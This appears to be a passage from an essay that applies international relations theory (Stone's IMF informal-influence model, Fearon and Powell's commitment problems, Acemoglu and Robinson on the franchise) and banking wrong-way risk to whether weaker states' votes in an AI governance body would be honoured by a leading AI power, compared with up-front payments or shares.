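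Structural power creates a commitment problem. A state with a good outside option can't credibly promise to follow a rule that would seriously damage its interests, because everyone knows it could do better by leaving. A weak state can make that promise more easily, since it has no better alternative. If the other members insisted on binding the leader in every case, it would leave once the stakes were high enough, and they would lose the benefits of its participation.

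According to Stone, members get round this problem with a bargain. The leader takes temporary control when its interests are strongly affected, and in ordinary times the members follow the formal rules, which give weak states a larger share of the votes than their power justifies. States rarely write this bargain down. If Stone is right, a follower offered surprisingly many votes should be cautious, because they may be compensation for the leader's freedom to override them.

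Malis and colleagues describe the book's model as a game with complete information, in which the leading state can veto a decision after the institution has made it. They think it fits the biggest decisions at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), such as amending its founding treaty, better than everyday lending. Those decisions need 85 per cent of the vote, so the United States, with about 16 per cent, can block them under the formal rules.

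The theory also implies that some seats are easier to override than others. The leader has the most influence where an organisation gives discretion to an executive, because a director can change a decision after a private conversation. It has the least influence where judges decide, because they must justify their rulings with legal reasoning. Open bargaining among member states falls in between, although a leader can still influence the agenda. So a follower might do better with a tribunal that rules on whether a training run breaks the cap than with a director who can grant exemptions, though it would be difficult to persuade a leader to accept the tribunal.

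Stone expects informal influence to matter more where power is very unequal and where the leader's interests change quickly. Both conditions could apply to AI. He also argues that as American structural power declines, the United States has to act with more restraint and formal rules should matter more. By the same reasoning, formal rules would matter less if AI increased one state's structural power.

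### Evidence from IMF lending

The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble on condition that they change their policies, for instance by limiting public debt. Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, asked how the United States could control the IMF with 17 per cent of the votes. The IMF's board usually decides unanimously and can't amend a loan agreement that the staff have negotiated, so a government that wants to influence the terms has to do so before the agreement reaches the board. The staff don't show the board their negotiating instructions, but the American representative routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before and after they travelled. In the crises in Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea, senior American Treasury officials took part in negotiating the details.

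Stone tested the theory on the IMF's records for 96 countries between 1992 and 2002. He sorted loan conditions into 19 categories, such as limits on government deficits and bank reforms, and counted how many applied to a borrower at each review. The monthly average was six. He measured a borrower's importance to the United States mainly by how much American aid it received.

Stone first examined which countries got loans. A country without a loan may not have applied, or the IMF may have turned it down, and the records don't distinguish the two. He used a statistical model that estimates the two decisions separately by assuming that some factors affect only one of them. He found that recipients of American aid were 39 per cent more likely to have a programme approved. Aid from other rich countries had no discernible effect.

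For the second test, Stone predicted that American influence would reduce the conditions, but only where the borrower badly needed the money, because a government wouldn't use up a favour from Washington without a pressing reason. He measured need by dependence on trade, the cost of servicing foreign debt and the share of debt due within a year. In a very vulnerable country with capable institutions, an increase in American aid of one standard deviation cut the number of categories of conditions by a third. For an average programme, that would mean roughly four categories instead of six. In countries less vulnerable than the average borrower, more aid didn't reduce the conditions. Vulnerability made no difference in countries that received no American aid.

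This pattern is better evidence than a simple link between aid and easy loans, which could exist because the United States gives aid to well-run countries that also need fewer conditions. Good management would be unlikely to reduce conditions only during a crisis and only in countries that received American aid.

Stone also tested whether borrowers with larger IMF quotas, which largely determine their votes, received fewer loan conditions, and found no evidence that they did. This may be the most discouraging result for a follower, although most borrowers have small quotas, so the data can't show what effect a large share of the votes would have.

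The results have weaknesses. Stone's other measure of closeness to the United States, how similarly a country voted at the United Nations, had no clear effect in either test. Park and Stone's *Lobbying for Conditionality* later found that IMF programmes contained more conditions of several kinds when American financial firms lobbied narrowly on banking issues, which complicates the earlier claim that American influence reduces them. Most of the wider literature supports the view that powerful states have influence. Steinwand and Stone's review of the quantitative studies, *The International Monetary Fund* (2007), found substantial evidence of it at every stage of lending, from the decision to lend to the enforcement of conditions. Malis and colleagues report the same consensus for the World Bank, but note that Copelovitch and Powers recently challenged it.

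The tests also measure a milder harm than the one followers mainly fear. The United States was usually doing a favour for a client state, which hurt the IMF's credibility and the members that wanted stricter lending. An AI leader that overrode a cap on training would remove a protection that followers had closed their own laboratories to get.

### Why weak states join, and when their seats fail

States can benefit from a body that the leader sometimes controls. Suppose a follower that joins gains 10 in an ordinary year and loses 20 in a year when the leader overrides the rules, and gets nothing if it stays outside. If overrides happen in one year out of ten, the follower expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 a year, so it joins. If they happened in one year out of three, it would be indifferent. The leader therefore has to limit how often it intervenes, and Stone thinks this is broadly what happened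 at the IMF. Members agreed on most economic policy and disagreed mainly about exceptions.

With AI, the rare cases in which the leader overrides the rules could do the follower far more harm. Suppose the leader overrides them in one year out of twenty, and in that year takes a decisive advantage that leaves the follower 300 worse off. Membership is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 = −5.5, so the follower should refuse to join, even though its vote would count 95 per cent of the time. But if the leader can go ahead alone, staying outside might be even worse, and the follower would join anyway.

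Stone's theory predicts that a seat loses its value when the leader cares strongly about the outcome and has a good outside option. In an AI body, followers might win votes on how to label synthetic images or which languages a safety test must cover, but they would be much less likely to stop a training run that the leader thought it needed to stay ahead of a rival. A follower that gave up its own AI programme in exchange for a veto probably wanted it for decisions like the training run.

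The follower's priorities can still differ from the leader's. A small country might care intensely about whether models give reliable medical advice in its language, while the leader might not care at all. The small country's seat could then be valuable for decades without ever restraining the leader on a matter of power.

### What overriding the rules costs

The main objection to the realist case, which Stone raises himself, is that a leader damages an institution each time it overrides the rules. An organisation is useful to the leader only if other states take part voluntarily, and they will stop if it serves the leader too often. He argues that the IMF has tilted so far towards American preferences that it has lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. This damage helps to explain why the United States intervened selectively. In 2001 the American government was itself divided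 over Argentina. The State Department and the National Security Council wanted the IMF to keep lending, while the Treasury was at first reluctant.

As with the removal of an entrenched seat, this restrains a leader only while it needs the other members. Followers could also try to make informal override harder, for example by publishing every contact between the leader and the staff, but if they succeed, the leader may leave instead. Goldstein and Sykes argue that the WTO's rigid rules, including consensus and an assertive appeals body, eroded American support for the organisation over two decades, and that the looser GATT was politically wiser. Malis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a model of an organisation that funds development projects. If its staff are very good at identifying useful projects, they can win approval without the leading state's support, so they stop catering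 to that state's political interests and it may leave. A highly competent AI inspectorate might have the same problem.

### Evidence that could refute the realist claim

The claim that institutions reflect power can easily become impossible to disprove. If the leader breaks a rule, a realist can say that its power allowed it to, and if the leader obeys, the realist can say that the rule must have suited it. Mearsheimer wrote that after the Soviet collapse NATO would have to "either disappear or reconstitute itself" to fit the new distribution of power. NATO then took in new members and new tasks. A realist can count that as reconstitution, but it is hard to think of a likely future for NATO that wouldn't have fit this prediction.

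Testing this argument requires measuring power without using the institution's decisions as evidence of it, and specifying in advance how quickly the rules should follow a shift in power. One testable prediction is that within ten years of a state gaining better alternatives to working through the institution, other members' votes will change its behaviour less, especially on matters it considers vital.

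Several findings would count against this version. A leader might repeatedly lose votes on questions that its internal documents had ranked as vital, and comply even though it could have left without losing much. Overrides might not become more common as its power grew. Or the leader's behaviour might differ consistently between two bodies with the same members and equally high stakes but different voting rules. This last finding would be especially useful, because differences in power couldn't explain it.

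Stone's theory is clearer than Mearsheimer's about what evidence would count against it. His explanation would have been in doubt if American aid had reduced loan conditions equally in calm years and in crises, or if vulnerable countries without American aid had also received easier terms.

Few visible overrides wouldn't refute either theory. In the model by Malis and colleagues, the staff care only about getting projects approved, but they favour the leader's projects because they need its support. An AI secretariat might likewise never propose a cap that the leader would reject. The minutes would then show the leader obeying every decision, so a researcher would also need to know which proposals the staff had dropped before the meeting.

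## When a leader would still honour a seat

Institutionalists and realists both expect a leader to weigh what it would gain by breaking a rule against what it would lose. They disagree about how those losses change as its power grows. Political scientists who study the causes of war have worked on a closely related problem, because a state choosing between fighting now and trusting a promise must predict what a stronger rival will do later.

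### Why a sincere promise can fail

Since war is costly, there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asked why states sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which is also the starting point of Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's theory of binding.

Fearon's model resembles hers, except that the rising and declining states redivide a good worth 1 in every period. The rising state makes a demand, and the declining state accepts it or goes to war. The rising state would win a war with probability p₁ in the first period and a higher probability p₂ in every later period. War reduces the declining state's payoff by c. Both states value a benefit in the next period at a fraction δ of the same benefit now.

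From the second period on, the rising state demands as much as it can without provoking a war, which is p₂ + c(1 − δ). To make up for this, it can let the declining state have everything in the first period, but it has nothing more to offer. The declining state does better by attacking at once if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

In words, it attacks if its expected loss of power is large compared with what a war would cost it.

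The states in Fearon's model neither lie to nor misjudge each other, yet they still can't make a deal. Mearsheimer's states, by contrast, fear each other because they can't be sure of each other's intentions. Even if it expects no invasion, Fearon's declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger. A follower could likewise expect a peace in which the leader ignores its vote on everything important. Better inspections wouldn't remove that fear, because they show what the leader is doing now and can't change what it will want later.

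Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. Its leaders might have liked to promise Austria-Hungary that they wouldn't push too hard in the Balkans once their army had grown, which could have made a preventive attack less likely. Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing.

The declining state has a commitment problem of its own. If it could bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position wouldn't weaken, and it would have no reason to attack now. Followers in an AI agreement would similarly like to commit to punishing any future breach. But punishment such as a trade embargo would hurt them too, so the leader can foresee that they might not go through with it.

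### How fast power can shift before a bargain fails

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a general condition behind several kinds of conflict, including preventive war, surprise attack and disputes over strategic territory. Two states again divide 1 in every period, and the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ) today. Each state can also use its power to lock in part of the stream on its own, for example by going to war, but this destroys some of the value. Let M₁(t) be the amount the rising state can lock in at time t, and M₂(t) the amount the other state can.

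The other state will accept only an offer worth at least M₂(t). The rising state can hand over the whole of this period's 1. From the next period, however, it can get M₁(t+1) by itself, so nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less. Its most generous credible offer is therefore worth 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If this is less than M₂(t), the bargain fails. Rearranged, the condition for failure is

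δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side measures how much the rising state's power grows in one period. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states save by not using their power. So the bargain fails if that growth is larger than the surplus.

Suppose δ is 0.9, which makes B equal to 10. The future leader can lock in 4 today, and the follower can lock in 5 by keeping its own AI programme going, so the surplus is 1. If the leader will be able to lock in 8 next year, the left side is 0.9 × 8 − 4 = 3.2, which exceeds the surplus, and the bargain fails. The leader can credibly offer the follower at most 2.8, but the follower can get 5 without a deal. Now suppose the same change takes four years, with the leader gaining 1 a year and the follower losing 1. The left side is then 0.5 in the first year and smaller afterwards, so it never exceeds the surplus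 and the two can reach an agreement.

Agreement wouldn't preserve the follower's share, though. After four years the follower can lock in only 1 of the 10, and since the leader can lock in 8, the follower can expect at most 2. A slow shift makes a peaceful bargain possible partly because the leader can make concessions while it is still weak. But it doesn't guarantee that benefits promised for later, such as influence through a seat, will keep their value.

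For a war between patient states, Powell's condition reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the share of the prize that fighting destroys. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points would cause one. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, because a probability can't rise by more than 1. In this simple model, nuclear powers should therefore tolerate very large shifts. They might tolerate less if a less destructive attack, such as sabotage of the leader's data centres, could settle the dispute.

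When a follower agrees to close its laboratory, the concession itself also shifts the balance of power. Fearon compares such cases to Finland's refusal in 1939 to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns doubted that he would stop there. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which states don't fight over a source of power if they can transfer it in small enough pieces, because no single concession changes their military chances much. Scaling a laboratory down in steps would therefore be less dangerous than closing it all at once. But in the peaceful version of that model, the stronger side keeps demanding as much as the other will accept, so the follower might avoid a crisis and still lose most of what it had.

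### A condition for obeying an adverse decision

Fearon and Powell explain when states can make a bargain. Once a follower has its seat, it faces a narrower question, which is whether the leader will obey a particular decision that goes against it. A simple condition can illustrate this, though it is only a rough sketch and doesn't come from either author. The leader obeys if

R + D ≥ g

Suppose followers vote down a higher training cap. Here g is what the leader would gain by acting alone, R is what other states can withhold from it or inflict on it in response, and D is the harm the breach would do to the leader at home and to its reputation. The units are arbitrary.

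| Situation | g | R | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift in power | 4 | 8 | 1 | 9 is more than 4, so the leader obeys |
| Only the gain has grown | 20 | 8 | 1 | 9 is less than 20, so it ignores the vote |
| Only the followers' leverage has shrunk | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 is less than 4, so it ignores the vote |
| After both changes | 20 | 2 | 1 | 3 is less than 20, so it ignores the vote |

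Either change alone makes the vote ineffective. The followers' voting weights and the amendment threshold aren't in the condition, so they matter only if overriding them raises R or D, for instance because other members treat the removal of an entrenched seat as a reason for sanctions.

The seat keeps some value after the shift because the leader would still obey any decision that left it worse off by less than 3. This fits Stone's prediction that the leader overrides the rules mainly when the stakes are high.

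R should also reflect how likely the others are to act. If followers could do 8 units of damage but the leader thinks there is an even chance that they will, R is 4. The leader's estimate of that chance may be too high or too low. A follower may also be unable to tell when the condition no longer holds. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, points out that outsiders find it much harder to learn which algorithms run there.

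### What AI does to each term

AI could increase the gain from acting alone because a small lead can compound. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a toy example of two economies on the same accelerating path, one a single period ahead of the other. The leading economy is about 20 times larger at the end of the first period and about 150 times larger at the end of the second. This result depends on growth that keeps speeding up, since under ordinary exponential growth the same head start would keep the ratio constant. A veto that delays the leader by one period would set it back far more if growth is accelerating.

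Great wealth might also reduce what a leader gains by taking a follower's share. People usually value extra money less as they get richer, and a leader that can already give its citizens almost anything may not want that small share very much. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such abundance to make cooperation more attractive. The argument works for material goods but less well for security, because a government's safety from its rivals depends on how much power it has relative to them.

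The leverage of other states (R) comes from several sources, and AI could weaken each of them at a different speed.

- **Chips.** Frontier training currently needs many thousands of advanced chips. Foreign suppliers can withhold them or the machines that make them, and rivals can find and sabotage the data centres that hold them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn that projects may not stay so visible or so vulnerable.
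- **Markets.** An embargo hurts a leader that depends on foreign customers and goods. Automated factories could replace many imports, although probably not scarce minerals.
- **Talent.** Foreign researchers can go home, and domestic ones can refuse to help a government that breaks its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that machine-learning researchers form a union to use this influence, and soon, because they will lose most of it once AI does the research.
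- **Military deterrence.** A truly effective missile defence would let a nuclear-armed leader strike first without fearing retaliation. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a state which expects a rival to build one might feel pressure to attack beforehand.

At home, a leader's government now needs people to carry out its decisions. Judges can rule that a breach is illegal, officials can delay it, and soldiers can refuse orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that even dictators need a coalition of supporters who could abandon them, and that AI systems loyal to the ruler could take over much of that coalition's work. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue more broadly in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would undermine liberal democracy. If they are right, D could fall during the race.

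AI could also raise D. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what a model instructed to obey both the American constitution and the president should do if the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. An AI official trained to refuse such an order might be harder to intimidate than a human one. This would help a follower only if the leader's law made the treaty binding and the government couldn't retrain the model.

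The reputational part of D would probably fall along with R, since it too depends on the leader's need for other states' cooperation.

### Three kinds of leader

#### A leader that needs imported chip-making equipment

Suppose a breach would gain the leader 20, D is 1, and an embargo on chip-making machines would cost it 6 a year until it could build its own. If building them takes five years, R is 30 and the leader obeys. If its AI systems help its engineers build them in two, R is 12 and the leader breaks the rule. Dependence on foreign machines protects a seat only while the leader can't replace them quickly. Barnett and Scher list how long a state would need to produce AI chips domestically among the questions that still need research.

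The leader could also stockpile parts before it broke the rules, and the machines it has already installed would keep working, so an embargo would hurt slowly at first. The leverage belongs to the state that makes the machines, and if that state sides with the leader, the other followers have no more protection than before. This kind of dependence therefore protects other members' votes only if the supplier is willing to accept the losses from an embargo to defend them.

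#### A leader facing nuclear-armed followers

The leader might lose 1,000 in a nuclear attack, far more than it could gain from any training run. But a follower is very unlikely to start a nuclear war over an ignored vote. With g at 20 and D at 1, the threat protects the seat only if the leader puts the chance of nuclear retaliation at 1.9 per cent or more. That probability seems too high for most disputes over training caps.

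A follower might accept the risk of attacking the leader's training run if the run could lead to a defence that makes the follower's missiles useless, since it would then be protecting its ability to deter anyone. It might still prefer a smaller attack. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reviews the argument that great powers would use cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres to stop a rival from building superintelligence alone. Barnett and Scher think a balance based on threats of sabotage requires an awkward level of security, strong enough to keep models from terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to see and disrupt each other's projects.

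Nuclear weapons can give a state influence even without a seat, though mostly on questions of survival. A state that trails in AI and has no nuclear weapons gains little unless a nuclear power treats an attack on that state's rights as an attack on its own. This assumes that the leader hasn't yet found a way to disarm its rivals with AI.

#### A leader that needs nobody

If the leader has a decisive AI advantage, R is close to zero. With D still at 1, the leader obeys only decisions that require it to give up almost nothing, unless something at home restrains it or it doesn't want what a breach would bring.

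A leader of this kind might still keep its treaties because its voters insist on it or because its government thinks breaking them is wrong. The follower would then be relying on the leader's character, as Nau suggested it should, and the follower's seat would make it safer only by making a breach more embarrassing for the leader.

### Why the usual ways of making a promise credible may stop working

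Governments have several ordinary ways to make their promises believable. They can build a record of keeping smaller promises, write the promise into a ratified treaty, admit outside inspectors, or arrange for both sides to carry out an agreement in small, reversible steps. They can also agree on penalties in advance, for example by placing money with a third party that pays it to the other side if they break the promise.

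All of these work by making a breach more damaging to the leader or easier to detect. Under a decisive advantage they may all fail at once, because they depend on consequences that no longer hurt the leader. A billion dollars held by a third party means little to a state whose economy has grown a hundredfold. Inspectors can still report a breach, but nobody can punish it. Reversible steps help while the follower can still restart its programme and catch up, but eventually it would be years behind. Even a perfect record of keeping promises is weak evidence of what the leader will do then, because it comes from a time when breaking them would have hurt the leader.

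*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* makes the same point by definition, and applies it even to treaties that the leading state signed before it gained its advantage. The essay estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that a state which develops superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage. The argument's practical importance depends on that estimate, because the rest is true by definition. The definition covers only constraints from abroad, so concluding that no promise would hold also requires assuming that courts, officials and voters in the leading state couldn't stop a breach.

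Other states may act on this fear even if it is mistaken. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, accept that AI may never let the United States shift the balance of power so dramatically, but argue that the risk of preventive attack could still rise if adversaries believed that AI might do so. They argue that the United States could reduce this risk by demonstrating that it wouldn't use AI to threaten other nations' survival. Fearon notes that a rising state can have reason to go further and give away or limit some of its new strength, as states in the old European balance of power sometimes did when they let rivals make compensating gains. Such power-sharing helps the follower by keeping R from falling so far.

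### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some agreements to share power are possible only while the winner is unknown, because a state that has already won has no incentive to share. They suggest that the United States and China could each promise now to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reaches superintelligence first. They reason that a state would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of getting everything.

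The expected share is 20 per cent either way, so the argument works only if states dislike this kind of gamble. Suppose each rival values a share s of the future at √s, so the first few per cent matter most. A rival with a 20 per cent chance of winning everything would accept any guaranteed share above 4 per cent, because √0.04 = 0.2. Its opponent, with an 80 per cent chance, would accept any share above 64 per cent. Both therefore do better with any split that gives the weaker rival between 4 and 36 per cent than with the gamble.

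If the stronger rival's chance of winning the race rises to 99 per cent, it will insist on about 98 per cent of what is at stake, leaving the other at most 2 per cent. The range of deals that both would accept shrinks well before the race is over. American models are some months ahead of Chinese ones, so that range may already have narrowed, although much depends on how each government judges its own chances. An ambitious government that cares about winning everything might also prefer to take its chances in the race rather than accept a deal.

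The argument applies best to states that could plausibly win. A country without a frontier programme has no chance of winning that it could trade away, so it would need to offer something else. So would a country that closed its laboratory before signing.

The agreement also has to be binding, as MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves state. Uncertainty about who will win makes both states more willing to sign, but it doesn't make the winner comply, because by then the winner knows it has won and must give up a fifth of everything to keep its promise. In the terms used above, an early agreement helps only if it also raises R or D at that later date. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI might eventually make agreements binding, for example through automated armies that verifiably can't break a treaty. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes a similar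 scenario, in which the United States and China agree on a fixed division of future resources and install automated systems to monitor and enforce it, but it doesn't assume that such deals would be easy to make or desirable overall.

The same reasoning applies within the leading state. MacAskill and Moorhouse think nearly everyone in the United States might agree today that no small group should be able to take complete control of the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain that power, those people will do more to keep it. So a follower that hopes the leader's courts and legislature will stop a breach has reason to support strong domestic checks early, while most of the leader's citizens still want them too.

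## Seats compared with money already paid

A follower that doubts the leader's promises could ask for money up front instead of a seat. A vote counts only if the leader respects it, while a payment that has already arrived may stay with the follower even if the leader pulls away. However, some money is easy to take back, and some seats produce results that last.

### Wrong-way risk

Suppose a company sells a bank an option that pays out if the company's own shares collapse. The option is worth most to the bank when the company is close to bankruptcy and probably can't pay. Bankers call this wrong-way risk, the risk that whoever owes you something is least likely to deliver when you need it most.

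The Basel Committee sets international banking standards. Its guidance *Counterparty credit risk* (2026) distinguishes general from specific wrong-way risk. General wrong-way risk arises when the probability that counterparties (the other sides of a bank's deals) default is positively correlated with general market risk factors. Specific wrong-way risk arises when a bank's exposure to one counterparty is positively correlated with that counterparty's probability of default because of the nature of their transactions.

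A seat in an AI body carries specific wrong-way risk. The follower's exposure is the value of the decisions it expects to influence, and the leader defaults if it stops honouring the seat. As the leader's advantage in AI grows, the exposure rises because the decisions matter more, and default becomes more likely because the leader has less to fear from ignoring the follower. The follower might also face general wrong-way risk. If AI made every powerful state less dependent on its partners, all the promises the follower held would become less reliable at once.

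The comparison with banking is limited because companies usually default when they run out of money, whereas a leading state would default because it had become too strong to need the follower. There would also be no court to divide the leading state's assets among those it owed, as a bankruptcy court does with a company's.

The Basel Committee's advice to banks still carries over fairly well to follower states. The Committee's *Guidelines for counterparty credit risk management* (2024) responded to failures such as the 2021 collapse of the investment firm Archegos, which cost financial institutions more than $10 billion. The Committee warns banks not to grant credit just because a client seems reputable, and not to rely only on strong contract terms. It treats margin, the collateral that a counterparty hands over, as the main protection. A follower's nearest equivalent is a benefit it already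 holds.

### What the correlation does to a seat's value

Let v be what the seat is worth to the follower if the leader honours it. Let h be the chance that the leader does, which depends on whether a breach would hurt the leader more than it gained. The seat's expected value is

E[vh] = E[v]E[h] + Cov(v, h)

Here E means the average over possible futures, weighted by their probability. Cov(v, h) is the covariance, which is negative if v tends to be high in the futures where h is low. A follower that multiplies the seat's average value by the average chance that the leader honours it leaves out the covariance, and so overestimates what the seat is worth when the covariance is negative.

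In this invented example, the leader has a 30 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The follower can choose either a seat or a payment of 20 now. The payment would keep half its value after the shift in power.

| | No decisive advantage (70%) | Decisive advantage (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the seat if honoured (v) | 10 | 100 | 37 |
| Chance that the leader honours it (h) | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.645 |
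| Value of the seat allowing for that chance (vh) | 9 | 5 | 7.8 |
| Value of 20 paid now | 20 | 10 | 17 |

Multiplying the two averages gives about 23.9, but adding the covariance of about −16.1 reduces the seat's value to 7.8. A follower that ignored the correlation would choose the seat even though the cash is worth more.

In this example, the shift in power cuts the seat's expected value from 9 to 5 and the cash's value from 20 to 10, so it doesn't damage the seat more than the cash. But the follower wanted the seat mainly as protection in case the leader pulled far ahead. In that future, the seat would be worth 90 if the leader still honoured it nine times in ten, but its expected value is only 5.

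Most changes to the numbers don't change the ranking. The follower should prefer the cash however likely a decisive advantage is, and even if the shift would make the cash worthless, since its expected value would still be 0.7 × 20 = 14. However, if the leader had a 40 per cent chance of honouring the seat after the shift, instead of 5 per cent, the seat would be worth 6.3 + 12 = 18.3, more than the cash. The break-even chance is about 36 per cent. Institutionalists and realists disagree about how likely the leader is to honour the seat after the shift, so the example can't settle their argument.

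Each unit of cash paid now is worth 0.85 on average, so a payment of about 9.2 would be worth as much as the seat. A follower that ignored the correlation would hold out for about 28 and might turn down a good offer.

### Money that the leader still controls

A payment spread over many years is mostly a promise. Suppose the leader pays 10 now and promises another 10 later, and is as likely to keep that promise as to honour the seat. The first payment is worth 8.5 on average and the second about 6.4, so the package is worth 14.9, compared with 17 if the leader paid all 20 now.

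Unlike a promised share of AI profits, a fixed instalment at least carries no wrong-way risk, because it doesn't become more valuable when the leader pulls ahead. If the profit share would be worth 10 if the leader had no decisive advantage and 100 if it had one, and the leader were as likely to pay it as to honour the seat, its expected value would be 7.8, the same as the seat's.

The Windfall Clause, a well-known proposal for sharing AI profits, relies on promises that companies may later have reason to break. AI companies would promise in advance to donate a meaningful part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world output. Dennis and colleagues think companies may be more willing to promise before they have the money, but warn that the sums due could eventually outweigh the benefit to a company's reputation. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement,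 in which investors' returns above a cap went to its non-profit parent. When the company restructured in October 2025, it dropped the cap and the non-profit received about a quarter of the shares instead.

Governments often fall short too, even when the balance of power has not shifted much. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich states, exceeded that target in 2023.

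The leading state may also be able to freeze money that another state has already received. Central banks keep much of their foreign reserves as deposits and bonds in other countries' financial systems. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. Russia still owned the assets but couldn't spend them.

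A follower that kept its side of an AI agreement would give the leader less of an excuse to take back the money it had paid. But if that money were held in New York, the follower would still depend on the leader's restraint. Gold in the follower's own vaults would be safer, although the leader could press other states not to buy it. The follower would probably be safest if it had already spent the money on power stations and vaccine factories. The leader could then take back the benefit only by sabotage or war, though some of the factories might still need imported parts.

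Even money that nobody can take back may not buy much security. In the example, the cash is still worth 10 after the shift, which may be too high for a follower that mainly wants to be safe. A leader with a decisive advantage could refuse to sell missile defences or protection against cyberattacks at any price, and the follower would be too many years behind to catch up by spending the money on AI. If the cash were then worth less than 5, the seat would be worth more in the future that the follower fears most. The cash would still have the higher expected value, but a government that cares mainly about that future could reasonably prefer the seat.

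### Shares in AI companies

Shares combine money with a kind of seat, because shareholders receive part of the profits and can vote. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests that one or more companies develop AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what human minds can) while people and governments around the world buy shares in them. A single country might hold up to about 20 per cent. Bostrom thinks this is more realistic than a new international project, partly because companies and stock markets already exist.

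A follower could get a large financial stake in AI with very little say over it, because shares that earn the same profit can carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, an ordinary share carries one vote, and each share in a special class, perhaps for founders and other key parties, carries 1,000. Suppose a company has 900 million ordinary shares and one million special ones, and every share earns the same profit. A follower that owns 180 million ordinary shares would receive 20 per cent of the profits but cast only about 9 per cent of the votes. The holders of the special shares would have a majority of the votes and about a thousandth of the profits.

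Bostrom gives two main reasons to expect shares to keep their value. Laws and habits that protect property are long established, so they may prove sturdier than an institution that governments invent for AI. Many influential people in the leading state would also own shares and would lose money if their government seized the company. The government could also promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. The company could place some data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the leading state broke its promises.

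But shares also have wrong-way risk. They would be worth most if the company earned enormous profits from AI, and Bostrom acknowledges that such profits would make it a tempting political target. The government could easily justify taking control on national security grounds. The influential shareholders might not help a follower much either. They would have good reason to oppose the government seizing the whole company, but less reason to object if it took only the foreigners' shares, and they might even profit.

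The leader could also dilute a foreign stake without seizing it. If the company doubled its number of shares and sold the new ones cheaply to its own government, the follower's 20 per cent would become 10. The company's managers could be a threat too. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that a chief executive who controlled AGI could outwit or simply ignore the board and the largest shareholders. Shareholders depend on courts and boards to enforce their rights, just as a follower depends on the leader to count its vote.

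However, shares could pay out when the follower most needed money. Dennis and colleagues discuss a proposal for a public fund that would own shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. They point out that the fund's value would rise with that of the companies, and so presumably with the disruption AI caused, making it a kind of insurance. The fund would protect the follower only if the payments continued after the leader pulled ahead.

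A follower might also need to keep very little. Bostrom notes that if AI creates astronomical wealth, even a tiny share would cover almost anything people want for its own sake. That share wouldn't satisfy a government that wants to be as strong as its rivals. He concedes that shareholding on today's terms certainly wouldn't persuade America's rivals to give up their own AGI projects.

### Why elites gave votes instead of promises

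Work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson seems to point the other way. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), they argue that rich elites in nineteenth-century Britain and elsewhere gave the vote to poorer people mainly because they feared revolution, even though the new voters could be expected to tax them. When the prime minister Earl Grey introduced Britain's electoral reform in 1831, he said its aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

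The elites could have offered money instead, but the threat of revolt was temporary. Once it passed, they would have had little reason to keep paying, and the poor knew this. The right to vote lasted, so granting it made the promise of future redistribution believable.

A simplified version of the model shows why. Suppose redistribution is worth 10 a year to the poor, and they value a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit now. With the vote, they receive 10 every year, which is worth 100 in total. Without it, they receive 10 this year and then only in years when they can threaten revolt again. If the chance of that in any year is q, the elite's offer is worth

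10 + 90q

Suppose a revolution would be worth 50 to the poor. If q is 0.1, the offer is worth 19, which is too little to prevent a revolution, though giving the poor the vote would prevent it. If q is 0.8, the offer is worth 82 and the elite can keep the vote to itself. Well-organised poor people are therefore less likely to get the vote, because their constant threat makes promises of money credible. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party in Europe, introduced a welfare state without extending real political power, while Britain and France extended the vote.

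In a working paper subtitled *A Correction*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) revised the formal result about when elites extend the vote. The exact threshold is therefore less certain than the comparison between a lasting vote and an unreliable promise.

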